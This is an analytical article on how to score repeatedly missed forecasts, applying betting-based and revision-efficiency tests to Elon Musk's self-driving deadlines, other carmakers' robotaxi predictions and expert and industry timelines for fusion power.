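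The result can also be expressed as a bet. Suppose an executive gives the event probability p of happening each year, and a sceptic starts with one dollar and bets everything on "not this year" each January at the odds p implies. After n misses, the sceptic has 1/(1 − p)ⁿ dollars. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes such winnings as a general measure of evidence, with successive bets combined by multiplication.

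The sceptic can also stop betting at any time without invalidating the test. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses Ville's inequality, under which a bettor facing calibrated forecasts has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Ordinary significance tests lose their guaranteed false-positive rate if the tester checks the data each year and stops when the result looks bad enough.

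| Stated probability of "within twelve months" | Probability given to five misses | Value of $1 after five misses | Misses needed to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00001 | $100,000 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.03 | $32 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.33 | $3.05 | 14 |

Five failed forecasts of "next year" are just enough to refute a speaker who meant that the event was as likely as not. If the speaker said only that it was possible, and meant a 10% chance, ten misses in a row would still have a probability of 0.35. The 5% guarantee also holds only for a forecaster the sceptic chose before seeing the record. If a journalist searches a hundred calibrated executives for the worst, as many as five could be expected to reach $20 by bad luck.

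Multiplying forecasts works only when their windows don't overlap. Musk's two-year forecasts of December 2015 and June 2016 overlap from June 2016 to December 2017, so multiplying them would penalize him twice for those eighteen months.

Treating overlapping forecasts as independent can cause a large error. Suppose someone says every January for five years that an event has a 50% chance of happening within five years, and after nine years it hasn't happened. Multiplying the five 50% chances of it not happening gives 0.03. But with a constant hazard rate that matches the 50% forecast, the probability of nine years without the event is 0.29. Multiplying gives too low a number because it counts the overlapping years more than once. The first two forecasts, for example, have four years in common.

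Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, deal with overlapping windows in forecasts up to twelve months ahead. They sort the forecasts into separate series in which no windows overlap, multiply the results within each series and average the products. If our forecaster repeated her five-year claim every year for ten years and every window closed without the event, simple multiplication would turn the sceptic's dollar into $1,024. Sorting gives five series of two forecasts each, and an average of $4. A sceptic who wants to be free to stop at any time has to divide that by 4.4, which leaves less than the original dollar. Refuting a vague long-range forecaster can take decades, while two misses are enough to refute someone who says 90% for next year.

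### What economists' tests can detect

Economists have been able to test revisions because they often forecast the same quantity, such as growth in a given year, several times before it is known. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called such forecasts weakly efficient if each one uses all the information in the earlier ones. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014) explain in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* that each revision to a weakly efficient forecast, and its final error, should be independent of the earlier revisions.

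They test the second of these with a regression:

final error = a + b × latest revision

For dates, the final error is the actual date minus the forecast date, modeled as a + b × the latest revision. An efficient forecaster has a = 0 and b = 0. If a is positive, events tend to arrive later than forecast even when the forecaster hasn't just changed the date. If b is positive, the forecaster revised too little, so an announced delay tends to precede another one. With a = 0 and b = 1, a company that announces a six-month delay will on average need another six months. If b is negative, the forecaster overreacted.

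Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests revisions tended to follow earlier ones in the same direction. One explanation is that forecasters dislike making large changes all at once. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) models a forecaster who always settles halfway between her previous forecast and the best current one. If she learns of an eight-month delay and nothing else changes, she will announce a delay of four months, then two, then one. Anyone who knows her habit can predict the next delay. A company that has to disappoint customers has a good reason to do the same. Later studies of economic forecasts have found mixed evidence of this smoothing. Messina and colleagues found no sign of it in the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts from 1975 to 2008. Where the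 revisions did predict the errors, the staff had overreacted.

Nordhaus's approach has little power in a short series. Five announced dates give four revisions and only three pairs of successive revisions. With three pairs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the date moves by exactly one year each time, the revisions don't vary, so the correlation can't be calculated. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that pooling several events makes the test more powerful when there are few forecasts for each. For an executive, that would mean combining the revisions for all the company's products.

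The pool has to include products that have already arrived. Otherwise a tester might treat later and earlier revisions as equally likely and conclude that five delays in a row have a probability of only 1/32. But a forecaster with a constant hazard rate of 10% will see five delays in a row 59% of the time. Wilkinson and Ferro also point out that revisions alone can be assessed but not formally tested without further assumptions.

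Their own test needs none, but it requires a full probability distribution for each forecast. The tester draws a random date from the new forecast and notes its percentile in the previous one. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and independent of each other. If a forecaster gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year and then shifts the whole curve to dates three years later without widening it, about 85% of draws from the new curve will land in the top 2.5% of the old one. Large moves of narrow ranges are easy to detect even in a short series of forecasts, but gradual moves take many revisions to detect.

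In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin look for people who change their minds too much. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a stated probability, and uncertainty by π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. They prove that for a rational forecaster the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. In their example, someone waits for two coin tosses and wants two heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in her uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

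This test can expose an executive whose probability for a fixed deadline keeps swinging, but it takes many swings unless they are large. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement, the sum of the squared changes in probability, has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their calculations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Someone who moves back and forth between 50% and 80% adds 0.09 with each change, so she would need 15 changes to pass 1.31 and 23 to pass the proved limit. Swings between 20% and 80% add 0.36 each, so four are enough to pass 1.31.

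The test can't show from one series of forecasts that someone changed their mind too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so an observer can reasonably go from 50% to certainty in tiny steps, with almost no total movement as the test measures it. Similarly, the probability that a product will meet its deadline falls a little each month that it doesn't arrive.

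The excess movement test also does not detect a forecaster who repeatedly says 50%. If she gives 50% for a one-year deadline and misses it, her movement is 0.25 and her uncertainty falls by 0.25, so five such misses produce no excess movement. Five misses at 90% produce total movement of 4.05, whereas a calibrated forecaster would average 0.45. For repeated short deadlines, a sharper test is (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a calibrated forecaster who gives each deadline probability p misses all n.

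Dates given without probabilities are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however erratic, some process would make a rational person likely to produce that series. A forecaster whose expected date jumps between 2027 and 2035 every few months could be rational if she sees a small chance that the event will take centuries, since slight changes in that chance move her expected date a lot.

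A scorer can judge the moves against the variance of the forecast, which equals the total squared movement a rational forecaster should expect by the time the event happens. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the variance is 90. The yearly delays contribute only 9 of this on average, and the nine-year jump when the event happens contributes 81. If a forecaster gives a standard deviation of one year, the variance is 1, and five one-year delays already add up to 5. Even then, the general bound shows only that a rational forecaster has at most a 20% chance of moving this much.

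### One mistaken belief behind many misses

Repeated misses can refute a speaker's stated probabilities without showing much about how the speaker will do on another subject. An executive may believe that a car can drive itself using cameras and enough training data. If that belief is wrong, every yearly forecast that rests on it will fail, so five misses reflect one mistake. All five still count fully against the stated probabilities, because the executive could have lowered those probabilities after each miss. But they provide little more evidence than a single miss would about how well the executive forecasts progress in batteries.

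Five missed deadlines for one technology are much weaker evidence that an executive is unreliable than misses on five different technologies. Suppose half of executives are wrong about 20% of the technologies they discuss, and the other half are wrong about 80% of them. An executive who is wrong about a technology misses every yearly deadline for it, and one who is right meets them all. After five misses on one technology, the odds are 4 to 1 that the executive is in the unreliable half, the same as after the first miss. The probability that the executive is wrong about the next technology rises from 50% to 68%. Misses on five different technologies would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 and the probability to about 80%.

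In practice, errors on one subject are correlated but not identical. If every pair has correlation r, the average of n errors is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.8, five misses count as about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of misses counts as more than 1.25. Nobody has measured r for executives' deadlines, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

How a person handles misses may carry over to other subjects more than the mistaken belief itself. Someone who still says 90% after four failures has been unwilling to learn from them, and that habit could easily affect their other forecasts. The closest evidence is from Augenblick and Rabin, who studied over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot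 on one event tended to do so on others. This suggests that how people revise is partly a stable trait. But the study measured how much people changed their minds, and the forecasters were not announcing their own products, so it is weak evidence that an executive who misses deadlines on cars will also miss them on robots.

Missed dates that share a mistaken belief are more informative about the next forecast on the same subject, since a speaker who still holds the belief will probably miss again. The reasons given for each new date are the best clue to whether the belief has changed. If a company says every year that the software needs only a little more data, the misses should count together. If it has replaced the sensors, changed the method and explained why the old one failed, the new date should be treated as a partly separate case.

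## Dated statements about self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts about self-driving Teslas go back to September 2013, when he said the cars should be able to cover 90% of their miles by themselves within three years. The table lists the main ones since late 2015. "Open" means the deadline had not passed by 6 December 2026.

| Said | Musk's words | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
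| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch, including the charger" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Feb 2018 | The same drive in "three months, six months at the outside" | Aug 2018 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | "Feature complete" this year, and "That is not a question mark" | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | End of 2020 | Missed, and still far off |
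| Jul 2020 | "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Jan 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a person this year | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Apr 2022 | On matching human driving ability: "I think we will achieve that this year" | End of 2022 | Missed |
| Jul 2023 | "I think we'll be better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | Missed |
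| Oct 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | End of 2025 | Missed. Texas followed in January 2026, California has not |
| Jan 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | A small paid service opened on 22 June, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed. Tesla served two areas, with staff in the cars |
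| Sep 2025 | "no safety driver by end of year" | End of 2025 | About three weeks late, and only for some cars in Austin |
| Jan 2026 | Service in "between a quarter and half of the United States" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Dec 2026 | "everywhere on Earth next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

The target differs from row to row. A cross-country drive is a demonstration that one car could complete once. Level five is the engineers' term for a car that drives itself anywhere, in any conditions, with nobody ready to take over. Most of the million robotaxis were to be cars that customers already had, turned into taxis by a software update.

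Musk drew some of these distinctions himself at Autonomy Day, Tesla's investor presentation on 22 April 2019. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him setting out three steps. The car would be "feature-complete" by the end of 2019. By the second quarter of 2020, it would be good enough that people did not need to touch the wheel or look out of the window. By the end of 2020, some regulators would agree.

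Each year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said Tesla would reach some form of full self-driving by the end of that year, and it never did. These windows don't overlap, so the sceptic's bet from the previous section applies to them. Suppose "That is not a question mark" meant 90% in 2019 and the milder words of the next four years meant only 50%. The probability of five misses would then be 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 0.6%, and a sceptic who started with one dollar would have $160. Among a hundred calibrated executives, fewer than one on average would do that badly. Five misses would be unremarkable if he had meant about 20% each time, but "highly confident" usually means much more than 20%.

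His slip rate has been about 1 since 2019. In February 2019 he expected the technology at the end of that year, and in December 2026 he expected it at the end of 2027, so his forecast date moved eight years in slightly less than eight years.

### Where Tesla stands in December 2026

Tesla now carries paying passengers with no employee in the car in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio) and three in Florida (Miami, Orlando and Tampa). The service areas total about 1,600 square miles. In October, Lambert described the service as keeping to low-speed routes and largely staying off highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee still sits in the driver's seat.

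Tesla's robotaxi service is growing fast. Its cars had driven 10 million miles without a driver by December, according to a company safety report described in 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the shareholder meeting. In October Tesla had reported nearly 2 million. An increase of eight million miles in six weeks would be about 180,000 a day, which is possible for a fleet that more than doubled in that time but high enough to suggest that the two totals may count different miles. In November Tesla overtook Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, in the number of driverless cars registered in Texas. By 4 December Tesla had 1,958 registered there, though not all of them were carrying passengers.

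The January 2026 forecast of service in a quarter to half of the country remains open until 31 December, and the service now operates in parts of two states. A July 2025 forecast is also open. In it, Musk said he was "confidently" expecting owners to be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026, but Tesla's AI chief has since moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, reports that Model Ys will come first and that Tesla has not explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars. Musk will almost certainly miss both deadlines.

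Musk has also been giving new dates for approval of the supervised version of the software. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected approval in Europe and China in February. On 3 December he hoped to have both approvals by the end of that month. Nine EU countries had approved the supervised version by the autumn.

The forecast for 2027 will be hard to resolve. According to trend.at, Musk said the software would work everywhere but that its availability would depend on regulators. He made the same distinction in 2015. It is fair, because a company does not control regulators, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a car could drive itself in a country that forbids self-driving. Resolution criteria would have to name something observable, such as Tesla's accident rate on unsupervised trips in a fixed list of countries, and be agreed on before the end of 2027.

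### The Hudson Labs list

Musk's other forecasts help show whether his record on self-driving is unusual. Hudson Labs, which sells software to investment analysts, has graded 151 of his public predictions about Tesla, made between February 2019 and May 2026. The 47 made before February 2022 are the most useful for calculating a hit rate, since all but two of their deadlines have passed. Eight came true on time and 36 did not. The other three have no grade, two because they run to the end of 2029 or 2030 and one because Tesla never published the figure needed to grade it. The hit rate for forecasts made in those three years is therefore 8 out of 44, or 18%.

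Thirteen of the 36 misses were predictions of events that happened late. Another 13 were forecasts of a quantity, price or driving range that Tesla didn't reach, including 2020 deliveries, which fell 450 cars short of 500,000. Nine concerned self-driving abilities or robotaxis for which Hudson Labs gives no arrival date, and the last was a fully autonomous car for $25,000. Some events are counted more than once. Tesla's September 2020 battery presentation accounts for three misses because Musk gave three earlier dates for it.

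Eleven of the 47 forecasts are labeled autonomy or robotaxis, and one of these came true. On 12 October 2020, Musk said a limited test version of the driving software would go out on 20 October, and it did. That forecast was made eight days ahead and concerned a release date, not what the software could do. He was right less often on self-driving (1 of 11, or 9%) than on all other subjects (7 of 33, or 21%), but the sample is small, and one more correct self-driving forecast would have closed most of the gap.

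Some grades depend on how the forecast is interpreted. Hudson Labs counts the 2019 "feature complete" forecast as a miss because Tesla's software still needs a supervising driver. At Autonomy Day, however, Musk treated being feature-complete as a step that comes before the driver can stop paying attention. The forecast missed on either interpretation, since Tesla had released no software for city streets by the end of 2019, but the size of the miss differs. If the test version of October 2020 counts as feature-complete, the forecast came true about ten months late. On Hudson Labs' interpretation, it is seven years late and still pending.

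### Lead-time ratios by type of task

The lead-time ratio measures how far off each date was. It is the actual time from the forecast to the event divided by the stated lead time.

In July 2019 Musk said Tesla would probably have a working European factory in 2021. The stated lead time was 891 days, counting to the last day of 2021. The factory near Berlin opened on 22 March 2022, after 972 days, or about 1.1 times the stated lead time. The other rows use the same method, with dates from Hudson Labs and a year-end deadline wherever Musk named only a year.

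| Task | Forecast | Named date | Happened | Days taken / days stated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start Model Y production | 23 Oct 2019 | Summer 2020 (20 June) | By 29 Jan 2020 | 98 / 241 | 0.4 |
| Open the Berlin factory | 24 Jul 2019 | End of 2021 | 22 Mar 2022 | 972 / 891 | 1.1 |
| Deliver a faster Model S | 29 Jan 2020 | End of 2020 | 10 Jun 2021 | 498 / 337 | 1.5 |
| Start Cybertruck production | 21 Nov 2019 | End of 2021 | 30 Nov 2023 | 1,470 / 771 | 1.9 |
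| Open a first robotaxi service | 22 Apr 2019 | End of 2020 | 22 Jun 2025 | 2,253 / 619 | 3.6 |
| Put a million robotaxis on the road | 22 Apr 2019 | End of 2020 | Pending | 2,785 / 619 | At least 4.5 |

The ratios rise with the novelty of the task. Tesla had built cars and factories before, but the Cybertruck, a pickup with a stainless-steel body, was new to the company in several ways, and no company had ever run a driverless taxi service on cameras alone. The Cybertruck row uses the first customer deliveries, so the ratio for production would be a little lower. The robotaxi row is generous to Musk because the Austin service began with a monitor in the front seat who could stop the car. Counting from April 2019 to the first rides without a monitor, on 22 January 2026, gives a ratio of 2,467/619, or 4.0.

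The six rows are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence, and some cases don't fit the pattern. Tesla's new Roadster is an electric sports car that needs no scientific advance. Musk unveiled it in November 2017 and planned to start production in 2020, but Tesla now plans to start in 2028. Its ratio is already at least 2.9, closer to the robotaxis' ratio than to the Cybertruck's. Tesla probably kept giving other products priority. Outsiders can seldom tell how much priority a company gives a task, even when they can judge how hard it is.

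Short lead times also inflate the ratio. In April 2019 Musk hoped to launch car insurance in about a month. It took four, so the ratio is 4.2. That is higher than the ratio for the first robotaxi service, although insurance was only three months late. The ratio for approval of the supervised software in China, which he expected in February 2026, is already 8.6 after ten months. A scorer should therefore report the delay in months beside the ratio.

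The ratio for a rolling forecast also depends on which statement it is measured from. Measured from April 2020, when Musk said robotaxis could be in some markets in 2021, the first service has a ratio of 3.1. Measured from January 2025, when he said June, the ratio is about 1 if a service with the monitors counts and about 2.4 if only a service without them does. His dates for the Austin service became much more accurate once Tesla had cars, a city and a launch plan, but this is weak evidence about his skill at longer range, when the project was still an idea.

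### Other companies' dates

In the middle of the 2010s early dates were normal in the industry.

| Company | Said | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | Several self-driving models by 2020 | It sold only driver assistance by then |
| Google (now Waymo) | Dec 2015 | Hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020 | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix from October 2020 |
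| Ford | Aug 2016 | A car without steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| Lyft | Sep 2016 | Most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | Nov 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in 2022. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
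| Waymo | Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | Far fewer cars, and about 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 |

Google's forecast was the best in the table. Korosec reported that Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, in the same article that carried Musk's two-year forecast. The ratio is 0.95 if "by 2020" meant by the end of that year, and 1.2 if it meant by the start. A service in a few suburbs is enough to meet Google's goal, whereas Musk wanted software for roads all over the world.

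Waymo did much worse when it forecast volume. According to trend.at, it now provides more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen US cities, which makes it the clear market leader, and it has plans for London, Munich and Tokyo. That is only about 7% of the million trips a day that its Jaguars were supposed to make possible, though the forecast said "up to" a million, which makes it hard to score. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was wrong by a far larger factor, but Tesla and Waymo made the same kind of mistake. Both took a working or nearly working car as a sign that thousands more would soon follow, but each new city needed its own testing, depots and permits.

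Part of the error was therefore the industry's, from roughly 2013 to 2018. Musk's autumn 2014 estimate was 2019 or 2020, close to both Google's target and the time Waymo opened to the public. If he had kept to that estimate, he would look like one of the better forecasters of what the best company could do. In 2015 he shortened it to two years, it seems partly because he thought the hard work was over. He told Korosec, "I think we have all the pieces," and said the rest was a matter of refining them.

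After 2018 the errors are mostly Musk's. GM gave up its 2019 date in the middle of that year and did not set another. Ford delayed its 2021 launch by a year and later abandoned the project. Musk kept naming the current year or the next one. It is hard to give his competitors full credit for stopping, since a company that closes its programme has no more dates to miss, and the launch date of Ford's 2021 car will always be censored. But by stopping they admitted that their old estimates were wrong, while Musk seldom lengthened the predicted wait when he restated his forecast.

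Musk also bet on cameras alone, unlike most of Tesla's rivals. Waymo and others add lidar, which measures distance with lasers. At Autonomy Day, Musk called lidar a "fool's errand", according to Dennin. Critics argue that cameras are not reliable enough in poor visibility. Tesla's driverless service in eight metropolitan areas shows that cameras are enough in some places, but the rest of his claim remains open. If cameras prove sufficient more widely, Tesla's cheaper cars could let it expand faster than Waymo.

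### Over-optimism or salesmanship

Musk may have believed his dates, or he may have named them because they helped to sell cars and shares, and much of the evidence fits both explanations.

Musk's misses on subjects other than self-driving suggest that he believes his forecasts. In February 2019 he posted that Tesla would make about 500,000 cars that year, then corrected this within hours to about 400,000 deliveries. Tesla delivered 367,500. One would expect him to be careful in a correction, but his corrected figure was still 9% too high. He has also admitted the pattern several times. "Sometimes I'm not on time," he said at Autonomy Day. "But I get it done." In July 2023 he said he might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he called himself "a little optimistic with time frames".

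He has not always promoted self-driving cars. In 2015 he agreed with California's decision to keep fully autonomous cars off public roads for the time being, because the data to support them did not exist yet.

Tesla's spending is the best argument that its forecasts are sincere. The company is building the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and plans to end Cybertruck production in 2027 to make room for it. A car without controls is worth very little if the software fails. More than 1,200 Cybercabs were on the Texas register in early December. A chief executive who privately expected another decade of delay would be unlikely to order them, but he could order them while expecting two or three more years of delay and publicly promising only one.

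Salesmanship explains the timing better. Autonomy Day came two days before Tesla reported its first-quarter results for 2019 and, as Dennin notes, shortly after a video appeared to show a Tesla catching fire in China. Customers were paying for the software in advance. A judge who dismissed an investors' lawsuit in 2024 accepted Tesla's description of such statements as "puffery". Ehsan argues that autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, so Musk would have had a lot to lose by announcing a date in the 2030s.

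Ehsan also noticed that Musk became more careful at the December 2026 meeting when, minutes after the 99% forecast, a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. "The taxi life is a hard life," Musk said. He warned against letting owners recover stuck cars remotely, and expected Tesla to keep most of the fleet. His AI chief's narrower plan for customers' cars is compatible with the 99% forecast, because the software could work in places where Tesla chooses not to offer it. Even so, Musk was bolder about the broad forecast than about claims a customer might hold him to within weeks.

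CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* repeats a reader's question about how many years to add for each of his qualifiers, such as "fairly confident", "quite confident" and "probably". The table at the start of this section gives no basis for an answer. He used "for sure", "highly confident" and "I think" in forecasts that all missed by at least two years. If his words matched his beliefs, the more strongly worded forecasts should have come true more often. They did not, which is slight evidence of salesmanship, or that he does not distinguish 60% from 95% in his own mind.

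The same reader says that a coast-to-coast drive took place about nine years after Musk first promised one, but that people plugged in the car. Musk had promised that the car would also charge without human help, so the drive fulfilled his promise late and only in part.

The most plausible explanation for Musk's missed forecasts changes over time. Until about 2018, sincere over-optimism is enough, because competitors with different incentives and technology made similar mistakes. From about 2020, over-optimism alone doesn't explain why his forecasts stayed almost as short after so many misses. He may have been responding to an audience that rewarded short timelines, or he may have been stubborn, and his public statements can't show which. Tesla's internal schedules might, because they would have later dates than his public forecasts if he was saying what his audience rewarded, and the same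 dates if he believed what he said.

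## Dated statements about fusion power

People in fusion research have long joked that fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. If that were literally true, the forecast date would move one year later every year, a slip rate of 1. The number in the joke varies. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* traces one version to the 1960s, when the predicted wait was 50 years, and another to a 1986 conference panel, when it was 25 to 30. Both versions implied that fusion power would arrive in the 2010s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

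Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, used 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 to test the joke that fusion is always decades away. They searched literature databases for phrases such as "years away", read the results and copied out the sentence in each publication that gave a waiting time, using the midpoint of any range. They sorted the waits by hand into those for a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion electricity to the grid, and those for commercial plants. Then they fitted a straight line and a curve to each group.

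They concluded that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and gave the waiting times for demonstration plants from their curve as of 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Adding each waiting time to its year gives a date.

| Year | Expected wait (years) | Expected date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
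| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

Counting from the paper's publication in 2023 makes each date a year later. The forecast date did not change in the last decade, which is the best evidence against the joke that fusion is always about 20 years away. But over the whole thirty years it moved 28.5 years later, a slip rate of 0.95. The wait shortened by only 1.5 years, so the joke would have been nearly right in both 1992 and 2022.

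The waiting time is easy to misread because it doesn't include the date of the forecast. In May 2026 Takeda told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, but that was the figure for 2022. Repeating it four years later moves the expected date from 2040 to 2044, although nobody made a new forecast.

The straight-line fits need the same care. For demonstration plants the slope is −0.25, so the expected wait shrank by a quarter of a year per calendar year, and the expected date still moved 0.75 years later each year. For commercial plants the slope is −0.43, and the expected date moved 0.57 years later each year. If both lines continued, the wait would reach zero in about 2105 for a demonstration plant and about 2100 for a commercial plant, although the demonstration plant should come first. The curve for demonstration plants, fitted to the same quotations, reaches zero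 in 2031.

### How much the 45 publications can support

Neither straight line is statistically significant. If expectations had no trend, scattered quotations would still produce a slope at least this steep 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% of the time for commercial ones. The curves fit much better (p = 0.017 and 0.004). Takeda and colleagues swap the two slopes in one sentence, giving −0.43 to the first power generation and −0.25 to commercial plants. Their table and the next sentence of the text have them the right way round.

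Only one of the 23 demonstration estimates dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the early part of the demonstration curve depends on it. Refitting the straight line without it changes the slope from −0.25 to −0.57 and the p-value from 0.21 to about 0.02. The remaining quotations suggest that the expected wait has shortened since 2000, by more than the published line shows. The quotations give almost no evidence of what researchers expected of demonstration plants in the 1990s, so the estimate of 19.3 years for 1992 is close to a guess.

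Twelve of the 45 publications are in the data because they repeat the joke that fusion is always 50 years away, in sentences such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Eleven of those are among the 26 estimates for commercial plants. One comes from a book whose stated purpose was to dispel that notion. People who repeat the joke are usually mocking forecasts, so counting it as a forecast reverses their meaning.

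Takeda and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that writers can cite whichever number they like, so the number reflects their mood. This argument has some merit. The wait in the joke was 50 years in every example from 1996 to 2011, 40 years in 2014 and 2015, and 30 years from 2018 on. The wait shortened as people in general became more optimistic, but it measures mood, not anyone's considered estimate of a date.

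Some of the coding is also doubtful. A 2020 report is coded as a forecast of a demonstration plant, but it said that a reactor would achieve a burning plasma, one that mostly heats itself, in 2035 at the earliest. Such an experiment generates no electricity. A 2022 statement that fusion would not power any grid "until the 2030s at the earliest" is coded as a forecast of eight years, which treats the speaker's earliest date as the expected one. One 2005 article appears twice, and its phrase "still another fifty years away" is coded as 70 years in one row and 50 in the other.

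A scorer would do better to discard the jokes and score the forecasts that have come due. The 2005 article set 2025 as the target for operating a demonstration plant, which nobody has built. A 2016 article described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away", which implies 2026, and nobody is selling any yet. The most careful early forecast, made by a US committee in 1989, put large-scale commercial use at 2015 at the earliest and "probably 2030 and beyond", and nothing has contradicted it so far.

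The same list includes a 2005 forecast by Garry McCracken and Peter Stott, who wrote in *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* that a power plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition repeats those words, which moved the implied date from 2035 to 2042.

### What fusion companies expect

Since 2021 the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has asked private fusion companies every year when the first plant will deliver electricity. Its survey is closer to a proper forecasting record than a collection of quotations is, because the respondents are building the machines and know they are making a forecast.

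| Survey | Who answered | What the share refers to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 firms | A 2030s target for grid connection is achievable | 71% |
| 2022 | 33 firms | Fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s or before | 93% |
| 2023 | 40 firms | The same | 88% |
| 2024 | 45 firms | Electricity to the grid by the end of the 2030s | 89% |
| 2025 | 45 of 53 firms | Electricity to the grid by 2040 | 84% |
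| 2026 | 56 firms surveyed | Commercial electricity by the 2030s | 71% |

Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares "over two-thirds" in 2021 with 71% in 2026 and concludes that confidence has grown. But The Engineer reported the 2021 figure as 71%, the same as in 2026. The comparison also omits the years between, when the share was much higher. The 2026 article also bases the 2021 result on 35 companies, but Physics World's *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (2021) reported that a dozen of them had not taken part.

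The fall from 93% to 71% in the table may not show a collapse in confidence, because the wording changed. In 2021 firms agreed only that a target was "achievable", which is weaker than expecting to meet it. By 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International, they believed that the electricity would be on the grid. The 2026 figure is for "commercial" electricity, which may be a harder test. The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) gives separate figures for grid supply and commercial viability. In that year 38 of 45 firms (84%) expected a first plant to supply the grid by 2040, but only 29 of 44 (66%) expected a commercially viable one by then. The 71% for 2026 is 13 points lower than the year before if it continues the first question, and five points higher if it continues the second.

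The group of firms also keeps changing. It has more than doubled since 2021, and between the last two surveys six firms joined and three withdrew, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). New firms have not yet missed a date. Firms that give up stop answering, so their forecasts drop out of the average, although a fair score would keep them as pending. A scorer who wanted a fixed panel would follow the 23 firms from 2021 by name.

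In the 2025 answers, 31 of 41 firms expected their own plants to deliver power to the grid by 2035, but only 24 of 45 expected any plant to do so. A firm that expects its own plant to deliver power by then must also expect at least one plant to. The association attributes such differences to different firms answering each question, but that explains this gap only if at least seven of the eight firms that skipped the general question expected their own plants to meet that date. More likely, some firms gave a target for their own plant and a forecast for everyone else's.

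None of these forecasts can be scored yet, though a plant before 2030 looks less likely each year. Even in 2040, the percentages can't be scored as probabilities, because they are shares of firms. If 71% of firms each thought the odds were slightly better than even, the industry's combined probability would be far from 71%.

### Helion

Helion, a company near Seattle, has given earlier and more frequent dates than its competitors. Its machine fires two rings of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, into each other and squeezes them with magnets. The expanding plasma then pushes back on the magnetic field, and the company intends to collect the resulting current without a steam turbine.

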